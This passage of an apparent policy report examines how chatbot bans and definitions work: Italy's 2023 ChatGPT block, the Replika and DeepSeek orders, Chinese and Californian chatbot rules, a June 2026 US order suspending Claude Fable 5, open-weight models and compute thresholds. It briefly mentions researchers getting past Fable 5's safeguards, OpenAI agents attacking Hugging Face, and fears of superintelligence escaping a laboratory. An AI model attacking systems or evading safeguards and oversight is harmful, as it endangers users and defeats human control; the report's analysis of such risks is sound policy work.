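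Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, including the four weeks of the block. Productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% in Italy. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by about 15% and had not fully recovered a month after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

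Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short period covered by the earlier study. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a drop of 8.7% for the first week alone. The two teams also used different comparison countries, definitions of a beginner and measures of output. The evidence therefore supports at most a modest loss for programmers, and it isn't clear who bore it.

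The two studies also disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues write that no rival general chatbot was available in any of the three countries they studied. Kreitmeir and Raschky are at least partly wrong, because Google did not launch Bard in the EU until July 2023. Bonabi and colleagues' claim is also doubtful, because on 3 April a contributor to an Italian mailing list, Antonio (2023), recommended Poe, a service that offered several chatbots including Claude. If many developers switched to other chatbots, both studies understate how useful ChatGPT was to them.

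Investors seemed to take the block more seriously. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) ranked listed companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or improve. Highly exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value during the block compared with similar European ones, and small and young companies lost the most. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

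A 9% loss is suspiciously large for a four-week block on a chatbot that was four months old. Shares in the exposed companies also didn't recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The economists suggest that investors feared further regulation, which is plausible, but something unrelated could have produced much the same pattern.

Their later, peer-reviewed article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), has a narrower and more convincing result. They ran financial analysts' reports through software that detects AI-written text. Analysts based in Italy used less AI during the block and published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Their forecasts also became less accurate.

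### Getting around the block

The easiest way to reach ChatGPT from Italy was a virtual private network (VPN), which passes a user's traffic through another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on 3 April and averaged 21 points above the expected level that week. The number of people using hard-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%.

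TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported a 400% rise in Italian VPN traffic, a figure from AtlasVPN, which sells VPNs. Details in S News show that AtlasVPN had counted installations, not traffic. The ten leading VPN apps normally had a combined total of about 4,200 installations a day in Italy. Installations more than doubled on 31 March and reached about 21,000 the next day. Over the first four days, there were roughly 49,000 more installations than usual, in a country of 59 million people. Many others may already have had a VPN, but most Italians probably just waited.

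Italy's block is a poor guide to how easily people could get around a worldwide shutdown. A VPN worked for people in Italy because ChatGPT was still legal in France and Austria. If every country shut it down at once, a VPN would not help, and people would have to run open-weight models on their own machines.

### The same model through another door

The Garante's order covered one company's handling of data, so the size of the model made no difference. A company running a chatbot on GPT-2 would have broken the same rules if it had collected the same data without a legal basis. The US order of June 2026, by contrast, named a model, Claude Fable 5.

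Italians could therefore still use OpenAI's technology. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on OpenAI's models, kept working. According to the mailing-list post, Poe offered GPT-4 and the ChatGPT model through its own website. Anyone who wanted to stop Italians from using GPT-4 would have had to act against each of these services separately or order OpenAI to stop supplying them.

Data protection law could in principle also affect the model. One of the Garante's complaints was that OpenAI had used personal data for training without a legal basis, and a developer can't easily remove such data from a finished model. If a regulator insisted on a full remedy, OpenAI might have to retrain or delete the model. The Garante instead accepted a way for people to object to future use of their data.

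In 2025, after complaints about deepfakes, the authority turned to users. It warned people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to generate realistic fakes of others (Garante Privacy (2026)). ChatGPT stayed online, and the warning concerned only how people used such services.

### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had used the same power eight weeks before the ChatGPT order. On 2 February 2023 it told Luka, an American company, to stop processing Italians' data in Replika, a chatbot that plays a friend or romantic partner. It worried mainly about the effect on children and emotionally vulnerable people. Replika had no real age check, and some of its replies were sexual. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million.

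On 30 January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot, which had become very popular within days of the release of DeepSeek-R1. The Garante had asked the companies what data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They answered that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them, but the Garante rejected this response. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy.

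OpenAI cooperated at once and had its service back in four weeks, whereas DeepSeek denied that Italy's authority had any power over it. A company that takes DeepSeek's position also can't easily use the argument that later won OpenAI its case, because a company without a European base has no lead authority that could take over from Italy's.

The order could not remove DeepSeek-R1 itself from Italy, because the model's parameters are public. A company in Milan could run R1 on its own server and offer its staff a chatbot that gave the same answers as the blocked app but sent nothing to China. This would resolve the Garante's concern about data transfers, but it also means the order would do very little to stop people from using R1.

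### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

Also on 30 March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The group argued that GPT-4 broke the law against unfair or deceptive business practices because it was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. It wanted the FTC to stop further commercial releases of GPT-4 and require independent assessments before OpenAI launched new products.

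Current users would apparently have kept ChatGPT, since the request concerned further releases. The meaning of "further release" is less clear. OpenAI might have had to postpone only its next model, or also stop selling GPT-4 to new business customers and stop adding plugins to it. OpenAI could also have easily avoided a ban tied to the name "GPT" by using other names, as it later did with o1 and o3.

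In July 2023, news outlets reported that the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had harmed consumers through poor data security or false statements about people. The investigation did not stop new releases, and OpenAI launched an improved GPT-4 that November. But the FTC has sometimes gone further than the Garante did. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. If the FTC had found that OpenAI trained GPT-4 unlawfully, it could have sought to have that model deleted too.

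### China's two definitions

The Garante and the FTC applied general laws to chatbots. China and California have written rules that define a class of them.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public.

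ChatGPT does what the definition describes, but OpenAI doesn't offer it in mainland China, and Kreitmeir and Raschky list China among the countries where it is inaccessible. If someone made it available there, the authorities could order technical measures against it. DeepSeek's chatbot clearly falls under the rules, which contain no compute threshold.

The rules on human-like interaction, in force since July 2026, are narrower. The December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China covered services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and styles of communication, and that interact emotionally with users. It would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over when a user talked about suicide.

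Replika fits this definition almost perfectly. ChatGPT is harder to place. Talking to it every evening about a divorce is an emotional interaction with a system that writes like a person, but using it to fix spreadsheets isn't. If one emotional conversation is enough for the rules to cover the whole service, nearly every general chatbot qualifies. A regulator who looked at the service's main purpose would probably leave ChatGPT out. The question is hypothetical until OpenAI enters the Chinese market.

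### California's companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human features and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity or technical help. It also exempts video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

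ChatGPT very probably meets the definition, because it can remember earlier conversations and talk about loneliness as well as tax. OpenAI could object that it sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but the definition depends on what a system can do, and the productivity exemption covers only bots with no other use. A bank's help desk bot that ran on the same model but discussed only accounts would be exempt.

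SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and to tell people they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. The law doesn't require anyone to close a chatbot, but anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages and for a court order to stop it. In an extreme case, such an order might keep a chatbot offline until its operator complied, as Italy's block did.

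| Rule | What brings a service in | ChatGPT | A bank's help bot on the same model | A larger model used only in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as used by Italy | handling personal data | yes | yes | through its training data |
| China, 2023 | generating content for the public | yes, if offered in China | yes, if offered in China | no |
| China, 2026 (draft wording) | human-like personality and emotional interaction | perhaps, if offered in China | probably not | no |
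| California, SB 243 | ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | very probably | no | no |

### What each kind of rule misses

These definitions include products that fall below every recent compute limit. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and sells it as a virtual girlfriend. Training takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and less than one five-thousandth of the threshold in the American state laws. A lonely fourteen-year-old can still become dependent on it. A compute limit can't address this, because the harm depends on who uses the product and how it talks to them. A compute limit also doesn't account for a service's audience, which is why the EU regulates ChatGPT as a search engine whatever model it runs on.

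Rules about public services do not cover what a laboratory does before it has customers. For example, neither China's definitions nor California's would have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. If a laboratory trained a model a hundred times larger than Grok 4 and used it only for its own research, none of the three sets of rules would apply. This is a decisive weakness for people who fear that superintelligence might escape from a laboratory.

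Companies can also change a product so that it no longer meets a legal definition. OpenAI could turn off ChatGPT's memory for Californians and make it colder, then argue that it no longer sustains a relationship. That might please lawmakers, since they roughly wanted a less seductive chatbot. But the underlying model would be just as capable, and OpenAI could still use it to help develop the next one.

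## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5

When an order names a model, the company that makes it can't dispute whether a definition covers it. The US government issued such an order to Anthropic in June 2026, and customers worldwide lost access to Claude Fable 5, the company's new flagship, for nearly three weeks. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

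### Four and a half hours

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards, especially against misuse in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

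At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Bloomberg saw a copy and described it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which The Straits Times published. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any "foreign person" access to "the Mythos or Fable models", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A former official explained in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export".

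The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:58 pm. A minute later he got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. The shutdown had taken Anthropic a little over four and a half hours.

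| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Older Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | released to the public | released to a few partners | available |
| 12 June | off for everyone | off for everyone | available |
| 26 June | still off | allowed for selected US organisations | available |
| 30 June | controls lifted | controls lifted | available |
| 1 July | back worldwide | access restored | available |

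### Two names and one class of users

The Commerce Department relied on export law rather than Executive Order 14409, which didn't authorise mandatory licensing. The threshold for the order's classified test wasn't due until August. Lutnick's letter set no compute limit, and the government published no capability test that Fable 5 had failed.

Because the order named the models, Anthropic and its customers knew at once what had to be switched off. The order also cut off all access to the models, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whereas Italy's 2023 order had left OpenAI's models available through other companies' products.

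But a list of names leaves out other models that can do the same things. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws that had alarmed the government. They included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If officials were worried about a model finding those flaws, they had stopped one of several that could. Their choice makes more sense if they feared that somebody would get past Fable's safeguards and reach the full abilities of Mythos, which the other models didn't have.

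The list would also have gone out of date. The term "Fable models" would probably have covered Fable 5.2, which was on sale by November, but not an equally strong Claude with a new name. Lutnick could have fixed that with another letter, but a treaty that listed models by name would need an amendment for nearly every release.

Nationality is an odd criterion for a cybersecurity risk, because it allows an American criminal to use a model that a Canadian hospital can't. The legal basis was also weak. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet he required a licence for every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department had also published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that using software remotely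 is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners". Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of approved companies and federal agencies at over 100. The permission did not extend to Fable 5, as Gold (2026) reported in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government was now approving particular users, which it could hardly do for a product open to the public.

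### What customers did in the meantime

People who used Claude in a chat window could switch to an older model, though they probably got weaker help with long or difficult work. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software had more to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that could call the model, including tools that automatically switch to the newest model, and then to disable or reroute those tools. It also told them to keep records of the change and check whether their contracts and industry rules allowed the substitute. The code change could be as small as a few lines that send a request to Opus 4.8 whenever a request to Fable 5 fails.

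One customer, Legion, sued the US government less than two weeks after the shutdown, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and it has Canadian developers who work from Canada. It said it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development" and that the harm was "existential". That seems exaggerated, since the model was three days old and Legion could still use the one it had presumably relied on the week before. Its more serious argument was that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority and could do the same to OpenAI.

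Security specialists complained that the order had hurt the wrong people. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, said it took tools away from network defenders and angered Europeans. The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, quoted a researcher who called the order "an own goal". Both objections are plausible, but neither organisation measured how much defensive work stopped, and many defenders could have continued with other models.

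### Anthropic's objection and the terms of the return

Officials were reportedly worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the reported weakness was narrow and had revealed no capabilities that other public models lacked. It didn't think the weakness justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That number presumably counts everyone who could have used Fable 5, since the model had been out for three days. Anthropic added that no company can make a model's safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

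The last argument won't persuade anyone who wants a halt, because a halt is meant to stop new releases. It works better as a complaint about unequal treatment, since competitors' models had similar weaknesses and stayed online. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law that set out a clear and transparent procedure.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a letter that Reuters saw, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). He also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to LB.ua's *США скасували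 обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same Reuters report.

Anthropic also publicly promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to assign staff to help test them, and to set aside computing power for government research.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July after the government obtained a change to the product. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI program that screens requests, and claimed that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocked a request, users would see a notice and Opus 4.8 would answer instead. The classifier also stopped more harmless programming requests than before. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, in an AI newsletter, reports that users soon complained about restrictions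 on coding and basic biology questions.

### What the public was told

Neither the government nor Anthropic published the letter of 12 June. Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter, but the department wouldn't comment on its contents. For the first few days, the fullest explanation came from Anthropic, which disagreed with the order.

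Later reports said that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the administration. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that nearly everything known about the case was secondhand, often from people with an interest in it. At least one security researcher who had seen Amazon's work considered it ordinary defensive research. Another report, based on a single source, claimed that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

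Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. But the government could have published the letter without the technique. Customers would then have known which law applied and what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. Without the letter, they couldn't judge whether Opus 4.8 might be shut down next.

### From one model to a general halt

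The shutdown of Fable 5 shows that a cooperative company can take a model offline in an evening if the model is hosted, meaning that the company runs it for customers on remote chips. Companies don't technically need the 60 days that Miotti's draft treaty would give them, though their customers may need that long to find replacements.

Fable 5 was easy to replace because the order left other models available. Anthropic could send people to Opus 4.8, and those who didn't want it could use ChatGPT. If governments banned the use of every model above GPT-4's level, these replacements would become unavailable at the same time. Most of the advice to businesses about rerouting would then be useless, and many would have to return to older software or do the work by hand.

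A ban on some users could again become a shutdown for everyone under a treaty that only some countries had joined. If members ordered a company to stop serving their residents, it could block those countries' internet addresses, as OpenAI did for Italy. Nationality is harder to check than location, so a treaty that excluded citizens of particular countries wherever they lived would cause the same problem as Lutnick's letter, unless companies had started asking users for passports.

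Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that cutting off everyone could have served a political purpose as well as a technical one. American customers have more reason to complain to Washington if they lose a product themselves than if only foreigners lose it. Still, Anthropic's technical explanation is believable, because it faced criminal penalties and had no records of its users' nationalities.

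The order also left the model file in Anthropic's hands. The company's American employees could apparently have kept using both models, since the letter restricted only foreigners' access. Like a withdrawal under the EU's AI Act, the order therefore gave no protection against what a model might do inside the laboratory. Outsiders like Willison could see that Fable 5 had stopped answering them, but it would have taken inspectors to check that it wasn't running inside Anthropic.

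OpenAI's users were less affected that month. At the government's request, OpenAI postponed the public launch of GPT-5.6 and first released it only to a small group of approved partners, but ChatGPT kept its existing models. Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers".

### Copies that nobody can recall

Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic controlled access to Fable 5's parameters. A similar letter about an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120B would not have affected the copies people already had. Reddie notes that this is why American export rules have so far not restricted published open-weight models.

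Moonshot's Kimi models are open-weight, and Anthropic said that Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and reproduce the same demonstration. While Fable 5 was offline, a foreigner with enough chips could have downloaded Kimi and used it to do the same, and the US government could not have prevented this by sending a letter.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and was free to download. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused the company of distilling Fable. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, senior officials then spent weeks discussing what to do about Chinese open-weight models. The options included sanctions,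 a trade blacklist for the developers, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

None of these measures would have deleted the copies already on people's disks. Sanctions and a blacklist make it harder for a developer to get paid or buy American technology, which might discourage it from building its next model. The cloud ban might have done more, depending on its wording, because few people own enough chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3 and most would have to rent them. But if the ban only stopped cloud companies from dealing with Moonshot, an American customer could still upload the public file to a rented machine. To prevent that, cloud companies would have to check which models their customers run, much as inspectors would under the stricter controls that Barnett describes.

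The industry strongly opposed the proposals. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter defending open-weight models, signed by Meta and Microsoft, among others. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted that principle was the only motive, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models and other signatories save money by using them. OpenAI also signed, although the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been pushing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

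Amodei didn't sign the letter. He wrote that he opposed a ban on open models, calling it protectionist and ineffective, but he doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He preferred to limit chip exports to China, prevent distillation and require safety tests for all models, open or closed. Tests of an open model would have to come before publication to be of much use, because a developer that finds a problem later can't add a filter to other people's copies the way Anthropic added one to Fable 5.

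The administration backed away from a ban. On 4 August it told American AI companies that Chinese open-weight models wouldn't be part of its new testing programme either (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had not put the models' developers on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, though Zhou did see narrower steps, such as bans on government purchases.

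In November, officials were considering a rule that would require American companies only to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. In October, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

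Technology was not the only obstacle to a ban. The government never tried one, and its other reasons to hesitate included the objections of large American companies and a visit from China's president in September. Moonshot is also outside American jurisdiction, so Lutnick couldn't have ordered it to switch off even the version it hosts itself. A worldwide agreement that included China could solve that problem and stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K4, but it would still have to deal with the copies of K3.

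People also modify those copies. The programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so a ban that listed only Kimi by name would not cover it. Regulators would need a rule for derivatives, like the one in California's SB 1047, and a way to identify them when their developers don't disclose the original model.

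## The same products under every definition

A general definition avoids the constant amendments that a list of names like Lutnick's would need. But the eight test products show how much the scope depends on which definition the drafters choose.

In the table, "unknown" means outsiders can't tell, either because the developer keeps the figures secret or because the definition is too vague. The compute columns use estimates, and the estimate for GPT-4 is especially uncertain. The superintelligence column uses the wording Sanders and Casar published on 23 September 2026. The last column assumes people use the model in its developer's own chatbot.

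| Test product | Over 500 million parameters | Over 10^24 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Exceeds people in most domains | OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level | Companion chatbot in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | unknown | unknown | no | no | no | probably |
| GPT-4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | probably |
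| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | yes | no | no | unknown | unknown | probably |
| gpt-oss-120B | yes | yes | no | no | unknown | no | unknown |
| Grok 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | unknown | unknown | probably |
| Claude Fable 5 | yes | yes | very probably | unknown | unknown | unknown | probably |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | yes | yes | very probably | unknown | yes | probably |

The parameter limit covers all eight products, including GPT-2, which few people would call dangerous today. A limit of 10^26 FLOP covers Grok 4, very probably GPT-6 Astra and possibly Claude Fable 5.

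DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would bar OpenAI from training gpt-oss-120B again, while the American bill's pause would let it retrain the model, improve it and publish the result. Oddly, the pause's higher limit would restrict work on GPT-4 but not on R1, the stronger model.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge that sets different limits. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4's estimated compute is just under the upper limit, but the estimate is far too imprecise to rule out a true figure a fifth higher, which would put GPT-4 over the limit.

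More disclosure wouldn't settle the five "unknown" entries for superintelligence, because the definition doesn't specify whom to compare the models with. GPT-4 gets a "no" because even Aguirre, who rated it highly, wrote only that it was on par with typical people.

Whether California's law applies depends on the service. Any company can build gpt-oss-120B into its own product, so the table has no fixed answer for that model.

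### What each text would stop

A "yes" in the first table can mean anything from filing a form to shutting down the product. The next table separates training a model from scratch, updating an existing one and using it.

| Text and limit | New training | Updates | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian treaty brief, 500 million parameters | banned | banned | allowed, but large clusters would close |
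| MIRI draft, 10^24 FLOP | banned | allowed up to 10^23 FLOP | allowed |
| Miotti's treaty, 10^24 FLOP | banned | banned | banned |
| US bill, pause at 10^25 operations | banned | banned | allowed |
| US bill, ban on superintelligence | banned | banned | banned |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | allowed, with duties | allowed | allowed unless the Commission intervenes |
| US state laws, 10^26 operations | allowed, with duties | allowed | allowed |
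| California's companion chatbot law | allowed | allowed | allowed, with duties |

Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft set the same numerical limit, but only Miotti's treaty would require OpenAI to remove GPT-6 Astra from ChatGPT. What a text forbids matters more to chatbot users than where it sets the limit.

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For gpt-oss-120B, 1% is 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half of what the MIRI draft allows, so OpenAI could give the model an ordinary round of fine-tuning if inspectors approved. For Grok 4, 1% is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, fifty times the allowance. xAI could correct some errors but couldn't repeat post-training on that scale. The information in the largest chatbots' parameters would therefore become outdated fastest.

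### Why compute limits drift

Developers keep finding better model designs and training data, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. If it falls threefold each year, a tenfold drop takes 1 / log₁₀(3), or about 2.1, years. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years, and a company could reach it without breaking the MIRI draft's limit.

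Estimates of r vary a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it between 2 and 6. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 by comparing models of different sizes within two open-weight families. A blog post from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three more estimates, which imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. The agreement among these three is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei and another is based on falling prices.

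MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. For each level of test scores, its author tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The combined estimate weights the levels subjectively.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2 times | 3.3 years |
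| Threefold example | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

The estimate of 60× a year leaves out proprietary models without good compute figures, and some of its trends start from models like Grok, which may have used more compute than they needed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the author replied that the compute needed still fell steeply at three score levels without such models. The rates at those levels were 17 to 26 times a year, which would mean a tenfold fall in eight to ten months.

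DeepSeek-R1 provides a rough check. It appeared 22 months after GPT-4 and used about a fifth of the estimated compute, which implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of at least 2.4 a year. The true rate could be much higher, because R1 outperformed GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that DeepSeek also seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute.

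Even the modest rates matter over a long halt. If research continued and the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, then after ten years a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one that takes about 6 × 10^28 FLOP today, more than a hundred times Grok 4's estimated compute. Barnett warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. Yudkowsky wanted to lower the cap over time for this reason, and the MIRI draft also restricts research.

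However, a halt might slow the drift by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer and from better balancing model size and training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the idea with an imaginary method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but improves it a thousandfold at 10^25.

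If most progress works this way, part of the past improvement came from training runs getting larger, and a cap would stop that growth. This is a hopeful argument for a compute limit, but the evidence depends on extrapolation and concerns the main training run. Reinforcement learning and distillation may behave differently.

A compute limit can also encourage the research that undermines it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that companies have another reason to use less compute if doing so keeps regulators away. This incentive is weak when exceeding the limit only means paperwork, but it would be very strong under a ban, because using compute more efficiently would be the only legal way to build a better model.

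Reporting laws have the opposite problem, because a growing number of models exceed any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Regulators may want to raise the thresholds to keep their workload manageable, even though models trained with a given amount of compute are becoming more capable. A complete ban would avoid this problem because nobody could lawfully add more models.

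### Longer answers and smaller copies

A finished model can also do better if it computes for longer on each question. Suppose a model finds a certain software flaw in 5% of its attempts, and a program can check whether an attempt worked. The chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The user pays for 50 answers instead of one, but the model's training compute does not change.

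Reasoning models do something similar within a single answer by writing out many intermediate steps. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) cites an estimate that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. With the full gain, gpt-oss-120B would perform like a model trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. The real gain would be smaller, since gpt-oss-120B already reasons before it answers.

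In *Beyond Training*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari (2026) raises the possibility that an ability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly could need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. That hundredfold reduction is far larger than the estimate Hooker cites. But Ansari is right that neither the EU threshold nor Biden's order attaches any duties to inference.

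Barnett has a partial answer. If dangerous results need a huge amount of inference, they may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching under the MIRI draft. But the draft would allow inference on existing models on those clusters, so inspectors would also have to find out what the models were being used for.

Ansari lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. None would be adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater agreed on five of the seven they checked. The ratings suggest that a government could control how OpenAI's customers use ChatGPT long before it could be confident about what a rival government was doing.

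*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation separates a model's abilities from the original training run, because a small model can inherit much of what a large one learned. The small model's legal status then depends on what the rule counts.

A student model with 5 billion active parameters might be trained on 10 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 100 billion. The formula for training compute gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP for the student's own training. Generating the tokens takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the teacher might have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

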